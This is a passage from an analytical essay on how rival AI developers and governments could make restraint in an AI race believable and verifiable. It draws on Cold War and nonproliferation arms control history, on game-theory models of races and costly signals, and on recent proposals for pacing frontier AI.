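The "missile gap" was a fear that the Soviet Union had far more intercontinental missiles than the United States. It took hold after the Soviets launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately expected the Soviets to have hundreds as early as 1959. American U-2 spy planes found few missiles, but they had photographed only part of the country, so a hidden force remained possible. John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in the 1960 presidential election.

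From August 1960, satellites photographed much more of the Soviet Union. Finding no missiles was now strong evidence against a large force, which would have been hard to miss, and in September 1961 American intelligence cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the actual numbers that year as 40 American missiles and 4 Soviet ones. Khrushchev wanted the Americans to overestimate Soviet strength and hoped they would back down, so this was not a pure spiral. The Americans instead built more missiles, kept building after learning the truth, and had more than 1,000 by the mid-1960s.

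Iraq had mostly given up its chemical and biological weapons but could not prove it. After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give them up under international supervision. Iraq secretly destroyed much of its stock that summer and kept poor records. When inspectors returned in November 2002 after a four-year absence, Iraq gave the UN a declaration of about 12,000 pages. Hans Blix, the chief inspector, told the Security Council on 27 January 2003 that Iraq had declared making about 8,500 litres of anthrax, and that there was no convincing evidence it had destroyed the anthrax. The inspectors found no stockpiles in more than 700 inspections over less than four months, but the United States and its allies invaded in March. In 2004 the American-led Iraq Survey Group concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991, and that Saddam Hussein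 had wanted Iran to believe Iraq might still be armed.

The strength of the missing records as evidence of hidden weapons depended on how likely a disarmed Iraq was to lack them too. Suppose an Iraq with hidden weapons would have failed to produce the records 90% of the time. If a disarmed Iraq would have failed only 10% of the time, their absence should raise a 30% suspicion to 79%. But if a disarmed Iraq would have failed 60% of the time, which is plausible for a government that had destroyed its weapons in secret, the suspicion should rise only to 39%. Washington and London treated the gaps as strong evidence of hidden weapons, which made sense only if a disarmed Iraq would rarely have failed to produce the records. The lesson for AI developers is to keep verifiable records from the start, because a company that has deleted its training logs may later be unable to prove what it did not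 train.

### Is China racing?

Whether China is racing is hard to test, because nobody can observe how fast it would develop AI if it knew the United States was holding back.

The 2025 Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that Beijing is not racing toward superintelligence. It describes a "fast follow" strategy in which China expects to need about ten years to catch up in chip production, accepts models one or two years behind the American ones in the meantime, and hopes to win by putting AI into factories, robots and drones. According to the post, a government that expected superintelligence soon would be far more alarmed about such a lag. The post names Liang Wenfeng, head of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, as a notable exception. It says that its account of the race comes mostly from personal conversations, so it is informed opinion and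 not proof of what Chinese leaders intend.

Like the data centre in the Bayesian example, the visible evidence fits more than one explanation. The small American lead that AI Futures Project estimates could mean that China is racing, or only that it is copying well. China's effort to make its own advanced chips also looks like racing, but Astral Codex Ten notes that China has long sought industrial self-sufficiency, so it would probably make the effort even if it were not racing. Diverting a large share of its scarce chips from commercial services to one secret training project would be stronger evidence of racing, since a country content to follow would have little reason to do that.

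Chinese safety rules are ambiguous as well. Poe Zhao, a technology analyst interviewed by The Indian Express, explains that a framework from a national standards committee covers models that deceive their evaluators, escape test environments or improve themselves, and recommends that developers validate safety during training. This is evidence that Chinese experts share some of Amodei's worries. But the framework is only guidance, and a government that was racing could publish it too. The binding rules apply mainly to companies that offer AI services to the public. They let regulators inspect training data and algorithms, but give no outside evaluator a continuing role inside a laboratory.

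American calls for restraint can look to Beijing like attempts to hold China back. Amodei's September essay combined pacing with chip controls, restrictions on copying American models through their outputs, and measures to prevent the theft of model weights (the parameters of a trained model). Zhao expects Beijing to assess such a proposal for both its safety benefits and its effect on China's position. The Chinese foreign ministry's rebuttal of 14 September complained of threat narratives and vicious competition. Zhao considers this a response to the essay's framing, not a position on any particular way of pacing, so Washington would be wrong to take it as a refusal ever to slow down. The Chinese state-run newspaper *Global Times* was harsher, calling the proposal an attempt to curb China's development and preserve an American monopoly, according to Alberto, who writes the newsletter The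 Algorithmic Bridge.

Beijing has more direct evidence of the American government's attitude than the country's data centres. Alberto reports that Trump refused a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". That refusal and tighter chip controls give Beijing good reason to think that the United States is racing, but they don't show whether Washington would still want to race if it could be sure that China had stopped. Amodei's statements are weak evidence on that point, because Anthropic does not make American policy.

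If China is mainly afraid of falling behind, chip controls may confirm its suspicions and push it to work harder on its own chips. But if it is racing, lifting the controls would help it win. Astral Codex Ten combines the two views, supporting strict controls while suggesting that American attention to safety could strengthen the people in China who favour caution. For such cases, Jervis advised looking for policies that would not fail disastrously if the assumption about the rival was wrong, though he admitted that neither governments nor scholars had fully worked out how. A limit that both sides can check is one candidate, because a frightened rival could accept it and a cheating rival would at least have to hide its violations.

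### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) found that more information can make a race more dangerous, even if it keeps teams from misreading their rivals. In the paper's model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then works with probability s, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. The number e stands for enmity. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

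For two teams, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| | Teams know no capabilities, not even their own | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **e = 1, µ = 2** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **e = 0.5, µ = 1** | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Complete ignorance is always safest, but it is hardly an option for real developers. When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams cut corners in the hope of winning, so the danger is greatest when every team is weak. When capabilities are public, the leader cuts corners if the runner-up is close behind. As µ, the importance of capability relative to risk-taking, grows, it soon becomes unlikely that every team is weak, while close races remain fairly common. Making capabilities public is then more dangerous than having each team know only its own, though it can be safer when there is less enmity and µ is smaller.

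Emery-Xu and colleagues added luck to this model. The chance that team i beats team j depends on their performance k (capability minus safety) and on a number m, the decisiveness of the race:

P(i wins) = e^(m·kᵢ) / (e^(m·kᵢ) + e^(m·kⱼ))

In this formula, e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. The winner is random when m is 0, and the better performer always wins when m is very large. In the main illustration, with capabilities between 0 and 1.44 and strong enmity, public information becomes more dangerous than private information once m exceeds about 6. When m is 6, a performance lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning, and a lead of 0.5 gives 95%.

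Public information about the teams' capabilities can make a race safer or more dangerous. If the teams learn that they are far apart, they compete less, because the laggard is unlikely to catch up. If they learn that they are close, they cut corners on safety. The second effect is stronger only when small leads decide the race, since otherwise cutting corners gains too little. For AI, this means that publishing capabilities would probably reduce the danger if companies keep overtaking each other, but could increase it if a slight lead in automated research is enough to win everything. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with cases such as the missile gap and the space race, but a few chosen examples cannot test the model.

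In both models, each team chooses its safety level once, so nobody can respond to cheating on an agreement. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can change their speed at any time while safety research advances steadily. The firms can then restrain each other, because each knows that if it speeds up, the other will too. This becomes harder when a firm can hide new capabilities until it deploys them. If the firms have agreed to go at half speed and one secretly goes at full speed for six months, it will gain a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival can react. On this account, openness about what companies have built internally makes restraint easier to sustain.

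*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), based on role-playing exercises, also favours disclosure, at least to government officials, because secrecy gives a flawed picture to people who have only public information. However, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites a finding that a moratorium on superintelligence is stable in more cases when the parties are less sure who is ahead.

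These results are compatible if they concern different kinds of information. Parties need to know whether a rival is keeping to the limit, but may be safer not knowing exactly how close it is in capability. Under a cap on training compute, a verifier could in principle confirm that every run stayed below the cap without publishing its size, since the size would reveal a good deal about how capable the model is.

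## Signals and self-binding: making restraint believable

Inspections take time to negotiate, and a government may want its rival to believe in its restraint before they begin. It can do something now that a racing government would find too expensive to copy, or arrange to face a penalty later if it breaks its word. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, called these sinking costs and tying hands. Mobilising troops sinks costs because the money is gone whatever happens next, while a public promise ties a leader's hands because voters may punish the leader for breaking it. Sunk costs can only reveal what a government already wants, but tied hands can also change what it will choose later. Scholars had often muddled this difference between signalling and commitment before Fearon, according to Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*.

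### When a signal tells a rival something

A signal is informative if a restrained party would lose less by sending it than it would gain from being believed, while a racing party would lose more. Suppose being believed is worth 5 to any government, because its rival then slows down. By switching off a large training cluster for six months, a restrained government would lose 2, since it had no urgent use for the chips, but a racing government would lose 9. Only the restrained government would do it, so a rival that sees the cluster switched off can infer restraint. If each government instead gave 4 to charity, both would be willing to do it and the rival would learn nothing.

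But a racing government may gain more from being believed, because it can pull ahead while its rival relaxes. If being believed is worth 10 to it, it will switch off the cluster too, and the shutdown will no longer distinguish it from a government that is showing restraint.

Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, argues that reassuring a rival is generally harder than threatening one. A state that will fight loses nothing by threatening to, because only states that back down suffer the consequences of a bluff. A state that disarms to reassure one rival is weaker against every other country too, so even honest states hesitate. A rising state also has reason to behave well until it is strong. American observers could therefore learn little from China's cooperative conduct in the early 2000s, and other countries would have the same reason to be suspicious of any country about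 to take a large lead in AI.

The audience for a conciliatory gesture may also discount it. *Quick on the Draw* (Kim 2022), a survey experiment on the American public, found that people readily saw the mobilisation of a small part of a foreign army as hostile but doubted conciliatory gestures.

### Four kinds of costly signal

Fearon's two kinds of signal differ in when the party incurs the cost and in whether the cost depends on the party's later actions. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, pointed out that these two properties allow four combinations, and named the other two instalment costs and reducible costs. The examples below come from *Decoding Intentions* (Imbrie et al., 2023), a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that applies all four to AI.

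| Signal | When the party pays | AI example | What stops the party from undoing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tying hands** | Later, if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test and evaluate models | Voters, customers or allies who would object |
| **Sunk costs** | Now, whatever it does later | Large investments in testing facilities | It can't get the money back, but it can still race |
| **Instalment costs** | Later, whatever it does | Continuing verification, or tools that account for the chips in data centres | Little, unless stopping costs more than continuing |
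| **Reducible costs** | Now, but it can earn some of the cost back | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret | It would lose the chance to recover its outlay |

Some of these examples are weak evidence of restraint, because a racing developer also wants testing facilities and models it can understand, and might pay for them anyway. Chip accounting is more promising. A party can stop it at any time, but a rival that has been receiving the records will notice.

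In Quek's experiments, all four kinds of costly signal made a commitment more credible when the cost was high, but only reducible costs did so when the cost was low. Quek's account mostly concerns threats, where a state recovers what it spent by fighting (bomb shelters are worth more in a war). To signal restraint, a state would need something like a deposit that it gets back for keeping its promise.

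States may also rarely bind themselves. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, argues that Cold War governments mostly avoided tying their hands because they feared being dragged into the wrong war. The corresponding fear in AI is of being bound to go slowly while a rival races, which is why Anthropic gave up its unilateral pause pledge.

### Reassurance in small steps

Rivals can begin with a step too small to ruin them if the other side cheats. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, showed that such steps can build trust if trustworthy states will risk more for cooperation than untrustworthy ones. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, present Kydd's model with simple payoffs. Two states choose twice between cooperating and defecting, which here mean restraint and racing. A trustworthy state gets 2 from mutual restraint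 and 1 from racing alone. For an untrustworthy state, these payoffs are reversed. Either type gets 0 if both states race and −1 if it alone shows restraint.

Let α be the stakes in the first round as a fraction of those in the second, and t the probability that each state gives to the other being trustworthy. When t is below one half, the first round separates the two types if

2t ≤ α ≤ 2t / (1 − 2t)

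If α is too small, an untrustworthy state will cooperate in the first round so that it can cheat for more in the second, while if α is too large, a trustworthy state won't take the risk. When t is 10%, the first step must be worth between 20% and 25% of the later stakes. When t is one third, it can be worth from 67% to 200%. Deep distrust therefore calls for a smaller first step and leaves less room for error in choosing its size.

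Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates, who played for money. As predicted, cooperating in the first round was a better sign of trustworthiness when that round's stakes were higher. Trustworthy players made up less than 60% of those who cooperated at the lowest stakes and nearly 85% at the highest. But when trust started at one third, pairs of trustworthy players still failed to cooperate in the second round 60–80% of the time, even at medium stakes. Students may not behave like heads of government, and the experiment was easier than the real world in one respect. Every player saw exactly what the other had done, whereas a government that delays a secret training run has to find a way to prove it.

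Anthropic's latest step looks too small by this standard. The company will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving future models. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news of his plans. Share prices move for many reasons, but investors evidently didn't expect the plans to do the company serious harm. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the offer to slowing a car from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Anthropic calls the wait an experiment, and only concern for its reputation stops the company from ending it.

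Rivals can also reciprocate each other's steps. Singh (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* that when Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators in September, Sam Altman replied that OpenAI would do the same. *Trust and Missed Opportunities in International Relations* recommends a series of such agreements, because each side can test the other's good faith without risking much. However, *Trust, cooperation, and the tradeoffs of reciprocity* identifies a tension between getting cooperation now and building trust for later. If a rival reliably rewards every friendly step, an untrustworthy party will take those steps for the reward, so they reveal less about its intentions.

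### Promises that wait for others

Someone still has to go first, unless the promise takes effect only when enough others have made it. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a party that restrains itself alone gets 0. If A's pledge binds it only once B has signed too, A gets at worst 1 from signing, the same as if both had kept racing, and 3 if B signs and both comply. Signing is therefore safe, but the pledge doesn't stop A from cheating afterwards, which would still bring it 4.

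The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited greenhouse gas emissions, could take effect only after 55 parties had ratified it, including industrialised countries responsible for 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. After the United States rejected it in 2001, the protocol could not reach the emissions threshold without Russia, which gave Russia considerable bargaining power. It took effect only in 2005. Similarly, if a pacing agreement required every company near the frontier to join, any one of them could block it. Without that requirement, companies outside the agreement could race while its members held back.

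A promise of restraint can also be conditional on events. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes that the two governments agree in advance on warning signs, such as a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, or unusual growth in the use of chips. When the signs appear, specified development work would slow or stop. This is less restrictive than a permanent limit on the pace of development, and governments may agree to it more easily while they don't know who will be ahead when it takes effect. But once the signs appear, the leader will know it is ahead and will have a motive to dispute the evidence. The promise is therefore hard to undo only if the parties have agreed beforehand on who measures the signs and what measurements would trigger the restrictions.

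### Promising not to build and promising not to use

So far, restraint has mostly meant not building something. Elon Musk suggested a weaker version after Amodei's September essay. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk thought research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. This might prevent customers from misusing them, but it would do little to reassure a competitor, because an unreleased model can still help its developer build the next one.

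A government's promise not to build a frontier model is easier to believe than a promise to build one and never use it against other countries. Breaking the first promise takes months of work on many thousands of chips, and a rival that notices can respond before the model exists, whereas a government that already has a decisive system could break the second in an afternoon. A government might still agree to the second more readily, because it would keep the system's medical and economic benefits.

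Patell and Guest (2026) examine this more difficult promise in *Demonstrating Restraint*. They are concerned with the preventive war described earlier, which another nuclear power might start if it believed that AI was about to give the United States a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to get its way on everything indefinitely. They doubt that such an advantage is possible, but fear of it could be enough to start the war. They therefore ask how the United States could show that it would not threaten another state's survival even if it could.

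They see two obstacles to making restraint believable. Conduct today may be weak evidence of conduct after a huge increase in power, and penalties that look large today may look trivial then. Intentions can also change, because new people take office or because power changes the people already there.

The paper's appendix models the problem. State A is either restrained or aggressive, and only A knows which. State B sees A's signal and either starts a preventive war, in which each side loses c, or waits. If B waits, A gets the advantage. Exploiting it is worth V to an aggressive A and nothing to a restrained one. Suppose c is 20 and V is 100. A restrained A would give up as much as 20 in advance to avoid the war. An aggressive A would give up as much as 120, because peace also lets it exploit the advantage. It can therefore match any sunk cost that a restrained A would accept, so sunk costs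 don't show that A is restrained. Patell and Guest find the same for instalment costs.

Tying hands works in the model if A's penalty for breaking the promise is at least V, or 100 in this example. Then both types make and keep the promise, so B can rely on it without knowing which type it faces. A penalty that large is hard to find. Ordinary embarrassment won't be enough, since American voters might not mind a broken promise to an adversary, and a dominant United States would have less to fear from foreign disapproval.

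Patell and Guest describe measures that the United States could begin now and others that depend on technology nobody has yet built.

| Measure | How it would work | What would stop Washington from undoing it |
|---|---|---|
| **Diplomacy** | Officials repeat the assurance over years and watch how the rival takes it | Almost nothing |
| **Model specifications** | Developers train models to refuse to help violate another state's sovereignty | Public procedures for changing the rules; but anyone with a model's weights can cheaply remove its refusals |
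| **Oversight of secret weapons** | Congress hears more about AI-derived weapons in Special Access Programs, the Pentagon's most secret projects | The prospect of objections in Congress |
| **War powers** | The president must consult Congress before a first strike, including a covert one | The political cost of defying Congress |
| **Escrow** | The United States keeps many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and uses them remotely | The host could seize or destroy the chips |
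| **Active shields** | Weapons can fire only after an enemy attacks | Locks that resist tampering, if the United States has no other weapons that would serve |
| **Automatic degradation** | An American first strike triggers the locking or destruction of key American assets | The trigger, unless Washington builds new systems without one |

A reducible cost requires a deposit, and escrow comes closest to providing one. Chips suit escrow because their owner can keep using them while they are abroad. But a country that AI had made enormously rich might not mind losing them, and a country with a decisive military advantage might take them back by force. The host could destroy the chips as soon as an attack began, so an aggressor would have to strike the host and its main target at the same time.

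Automatic punishment has a partial precedent in the 2015 Iran nuclear deal. If a participant reported a serious violation, UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A machine that disabled American data centres would need far better evidence than a complaint, because an enemy might fake an American attack to set it off.

The most complete solution would be to make AI systems that are unable or unwilling to help dominate another country. Nobody can yet make a model refuse reliably. The rival would also have to be sure that there was no secret model without the restriction, that the permitted models would not design one, and that the permitted models' ordinary scientific discoveries would not lead to new weapons. Verifying a promise not to use AI for domination would therefore require much the same search for hidden chips as verifying a promise not to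 build it.

Patell and Guest conclude that credible restraint is very hard to achieve if the rival is sure that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and will want to exploit it. It is much easier if the rival has doubts. Suppose Beijing rates the harm of being dominated at 100 and the harm of a preventive war at 20, so that it attacks when the probability of being dominated exceeds 20%. If it sees a 60% chance that the United States will gain the advantage and a 40% chance that Washington would then exploit it, that probability is 24%. Lowering the second figure to 30% reduces the probability to 18%, and Beijing waits. Several modest measures might lower it that far, even though none would convince a rival that expected the worst. They might also backfire, since a rival could take new rules for AI-derived weapons as a sign that such weapons were close.

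### Binding by law

A government can make its promise harder to break by passing a law. The EU's AI Act is the strongest existing example. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from the developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, and have them restricted or withdrawn from the European market. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Repealing these powers would take a Commission proposal and the agreement of the European Parliament and a qualified majority of member states. That would be slow but possible. In November 2025 the Commission itself proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk systems.

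The Act would still make a poor pacing agreement. It sets no limit on how fast a company may advance, and it exempts military systems and research on models not yet on the market, which is where a rival would look for a secret race. The fine may also be too small. A company with a turnover of €50 billion would risk €1.5 billion, which it might pay for a lasting lead.

California and New York have passed laws on frontier AI, but Congress had enacted no bill to regulate it by early December 2026. A federal statute would be harder to undo than an executive order. President Joe Biden's order of October 2023 required developers to tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. To repeal a statute, a president needs both houses of Congress. Amodei wants legislation to include a speed limit on automated research and, according to thezvi,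 opposes a federal law that would broadly override state ones. Keeping the state laws would also make the limits harder to remove, since a state's rules could stay in place even if Congress repealed its own.

Much would depend on the law's wording. If it only permits a regulator to slow development, the next president can appoint one who never does. If the law itself sets the limit, the government can still interpret it narrowly. The War Powers Resolution requires presidents to end hostilities within 60 days unless Congress approves them, but as Patell and Guest recount, the Obama administration argued in 2011 that its air strikes in Libya were not "hostilities" under the law. A limit on AI companies might also not cover the government's own projects, which may be what Beijing fears most.

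China's leaders face no independent courts or opposition party that could hold them to their own laws. A Chinese statute would therefore constrain its government less than an American one would, and American legislators may be reluctant to accept the stronger constraint. They could write a law that suspends its limits if China exceeds them. But a president who wanted to race could then claim that China had cheated, unless the law specified what evidence was required.

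## What arms control verified, and where it failed

Governments have argued about how much evidence is enough to show compliance since the 1950s, when the United States and the Soviet Union began to negotiate limits on nuclear weapons. Under the treaties that followed, different parties monitored different things, from explosions and silos to kilograms of uranium, but the largest known violations took place where nobody was monitoring.

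### Three inspections a year or seven

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 while they negotiated a permanent ban in Geneva. No inspectors checked this moratorium. The Soviet Union announced on 30 August 1961 that it would resume testing, and did so two days later. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) counts more than 200 tests by the two superpowers over 1961 and 1962.

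A permanent nuclear test ban needed some way to detect underground tests. Explosions in the atmosphere spread fallout that other countries can detect, but the seismometers of the time could not always tell a buried explosion from an earthquake. Scientists from both blocs had concluded in 1958 that a network of 170 control posts would detect 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons, about a third the size of the Hiroshima bomb. The United States wanted to send inspectors to the site of any tremor that remained suspicious.

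The American demand fell from 20 visits a year to seven by February 1963, according to TIME's *World Test Ban Chronology*, while the Soviet offer never rose above three. The dispute arose partly from a misunderstanding. The State Department Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII* recounts that the American negotiator Arthur Dean held two informal conversations without an interpreter, after which Soviet officials believed that Washington would accept two to four visits. In *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, Kennedy (1963) replied that the only number Dean had mentioned was eight to ten, already a large cut from an earlier demand for 12 to 20.

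The State Department Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for the File*, a note by CIA director John McCone, gives some idea of what the difference was worth. William Foster, who ran the American arms control agency, expected 40 or 50 suspicious tremors in the Soviet Union each year and thought that intelligence might explain as many as half of them. Suppose that 24 remained and inspectors chose among them at random. If one was a secret test, three inspections would find it with a probability of 3/24, or 12.5%, and seven would find it with a probability of 29%. Now suppose that six were tests, roughly the number that American designers thought they would need to turn one new device into even a limited weapon. The chance that three inspections would find at least one is

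1 − (18 × 17 × 16) / (24 × 23 × 22) ≈ 60%

With seven inspections it is 91%. Seven inspections a year instead of three would have made a series of tests much riskier, but neither number could rule out a single test. Foster similarly thought the Soviets could probably get away with one test or a few but not with a meaningful series, and he told McCone that six inspections would be acceptable. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, describes both three and seven as political judgments about how much doubt to tolerate.

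Besides tests, Soviet leaders had a military weakness to hide, which the supposed missile gap had concealed. In memoirs quoted by Burr and Montford, Khrushchev said that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". The Soviet complaint that inspectors would be spies also had some basis, since Eisenhower had hoped that inspections would open up Soviet society to outside observers.

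On 15 July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew his offer of two or three inspection visits, according to a cable in the State Department Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. Three weeks later the three governments signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which they could monitor from outside each other's territory, and left underground tests legal. The treaty ended most of the radioactive fallout, but it also made underground testing routine, and the superpowers went on improving their weapons. A similar bargain in AI might limit the construction of very large data centres, which satellites can photograph, and leave out whatever runs inside them.

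### From satellites to the factory gate

The next agreements also limited things the parties could see from a distance. Lamberth and Scharre's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* points out that states relied on their own intelligence to check compliance with SALT I (1972), SALT II (1979) and the 1972 treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles. The two sides promised not to interfere with each other's satellites. SALT I counted silos and submarine launch tubes, because a silo takes a long time to dig and stays where it is. It did not limit the number of warheads on each missile, which satellites can't see, and both countries responded by putting several warheads on many of their missiles.

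Satellites detected one large violation in 1983, when they photographed a giant radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in a part of Siberia where the missile defence treaty did not allow it. The Soviet government denied for six years that the radar broke the treaty before admitting that it did.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 finally let inspectors in. It banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, and by 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 of them while inspectors from the other side watched. For 13 years, American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, where they could check every departing vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

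The Votkinsk factory continued to make the SS-25, a permitted missile that closely resembled the banned SS-20. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) uses the two missiles to show how much arms control depends on physical measurement. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 one, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads or X-raying the canister. There is not yet a comparable measurement of a trained model that experts on both sides would accept as proof of what it can do.

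The INF Treaty's inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty had provided. When the United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned cruise missile, it could no longer send inspectors to check. The United States left the treaty in 2019.

START I, which took effect in 1994, combined satellites, inspections and permanent monitors at factory gates. Its successor, New START, began in 2011 and replaced the permanent monitors with lists and spot checks. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's summary, it allowed each country 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each side gave the other a list of its forces twice a year and reported changes in between. Up to 18 times a year, inspectors could arrive at short notice, pick a missile, and check whether it carried the declared number of warheads. They saw only a small sample, but the host did not know which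 missile they would pick, so it risked being caught for any false entry.

The scheme worked for nine years, with more than 300 inspections. The parties then paused inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. Russia formally halted them in August 2022 and suspended its participation six months later, citing Western support for Ukraine (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). Both governments said they would keep to the limits, but American knowledge soon became less exact. An official assessment quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* concluded only that Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024.

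In September 2025 the Kremlin offered to observe New START's limits for another year without verification. President Trump said this sounded like a good idea but apparently never replied, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?* reports that the administration considers future arms control impossible without China.

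In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues scored the verification provisions of 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100, based on features such as how intrusive inspections could be and whether a state could refuse them.

| Agreement | Score |
|---|---|
| START I | 58.69 |
| New START | 56.84 |
| INF Treaty | 53.74 |
| Iran nuclear deal (2015) | 48.82 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.82 |

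The researchers attribute the high scores of the American-Soviet treaties more to political symmetry than to the danger of the weapons, since both sides had the same reasons and ability to demand inspections. The scores depend on weights the researchers chose, and they reflect how a treaty was designed, not how long it lasted. New START ranked second, but one party still stopped inspections under it over a war the treaty did not cover.

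### What the IAEA counted, and what Iraq left out

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that countries which have promised not to build nuclear weapons are not diverting civilian nuclear material to make them. The agency specifies how large a diversion its inspectors should be able to detect, and how soon. The size threshold, called a significant quantity, is roughly the amount of material from which a country might be able to make one bomb, allowing for losses during production. The time limits, called timeliness goals, are based on how long the country would need to turn the material into bomb parts.

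| Material | Significant quantity | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| **Separated plutonium** | 8 kg | One month |
| **Fresh highly enriched uranium** | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| **Plutonium in spent fuel** | 8 kg | Three months |
| **Low-enriched uranium** | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

A limit on training would need the same two numbers. Under the assumptions used earlier, 50,000 hidden H100s could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in 58 days, so a verifier would have to find a cluster of that size within a few weeks.

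To check a plant, inspectors compare its books with what they can measure:

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The amount of nuclear material unaccounted for is never exactly zero where the material flows through pipes as a liquid or powder. A plant that separates eight tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1% could be wrong by 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, so the IAEA adds cameras, seals and more frequent measurements. Chips are easier to account for because they are whole objects, and an honest count of them has no margin of error.

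But such accounts cover only what a country declares. During the 1980s IAEA inspectors visited Iraq's declared reactors and fuel at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year and found them in order. In practice they went only where Iraq had declared nuclear material. Other buildings in the same complex belonged to a secret uranium enrichment programme that employed thousands of people there and at undeclared sites elsewhere. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also began a crash plan to extract the highly enriched uranium from its declared reactor fuel, hoping to finish a bomb before anyone could stop it.

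The Gulf War interrupted both efforts. The inspectors who uncovered them in 1991 had powers that no government would accept in an ordinary treaty. The UN Security Council had imposed those powers on Iraq after its defeat.

The IAEA's governors responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol. A country that accepts it must also report its uranium mines, its factories for centrifuge parts and its relevant research. Inspectors may visit at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if already at the site, and swab surfaces for traces of enriched uranium. These traces can survive a thorough clean-up, whereas a training run leaves much less evidence once its operator has deleted the logs.

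The protocol is voluntary, and inspectors still depend on tips. Wasil and colleagues describe how an Iranian opposition group publicly exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, and inspectors confirmed it afterwards. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted limits and extensive monitoring. The United States left the deal in 2018, while the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was complying. The monitoring had worked, but it could not prevent the United States from leaving.

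### The inspection that nobody has demanded

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has 193 members. Its inspectors routinely visit declared chemical plants, and by 2023 they had confirmed that members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles, about 72,000 tonnes. The convention also addresses the problem that Iraq exposed, because any member that suspects another of cheating can demand a challenge inspection at any site, declared or not. The suspect gets as little as 12 hours' notice and cannot refuse. Only a three-quarters vote of the 41-member Executive Council, within 12 hours, can stop the inspection.

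No member appears ever to have demanded an inspection of another member, although several have accused others of violations. A government that demands an inspection has to accuse another country openly and may have to reveal how it got its information. If inspectors then find nothing, the accuser is embarrassed and the suspect can claim to be innocent.

Even good evidence of a violation may not bring a prompt penalty. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and went on using chemical weapons. Investigations by the inspectors' organisation confirmed this, but Russia protected Syria in the Security Council, and the convention's members did not suspend any of Syria's rights until 2021.

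The threat of a challenge inspection may still have deterred some cheating, though a government planning a violation can see that nobody has carried one out in nearly three decades. New START's inspectors could use their 18 visits a year as they liked without accusing anyone, so a visit gave the host no reason to take offence. For data centres, a yearly quota of inspections would probably be more useful than a stronger right to inspect that every government is afraid to use.

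### An unverified promise: Soviet biological weapons

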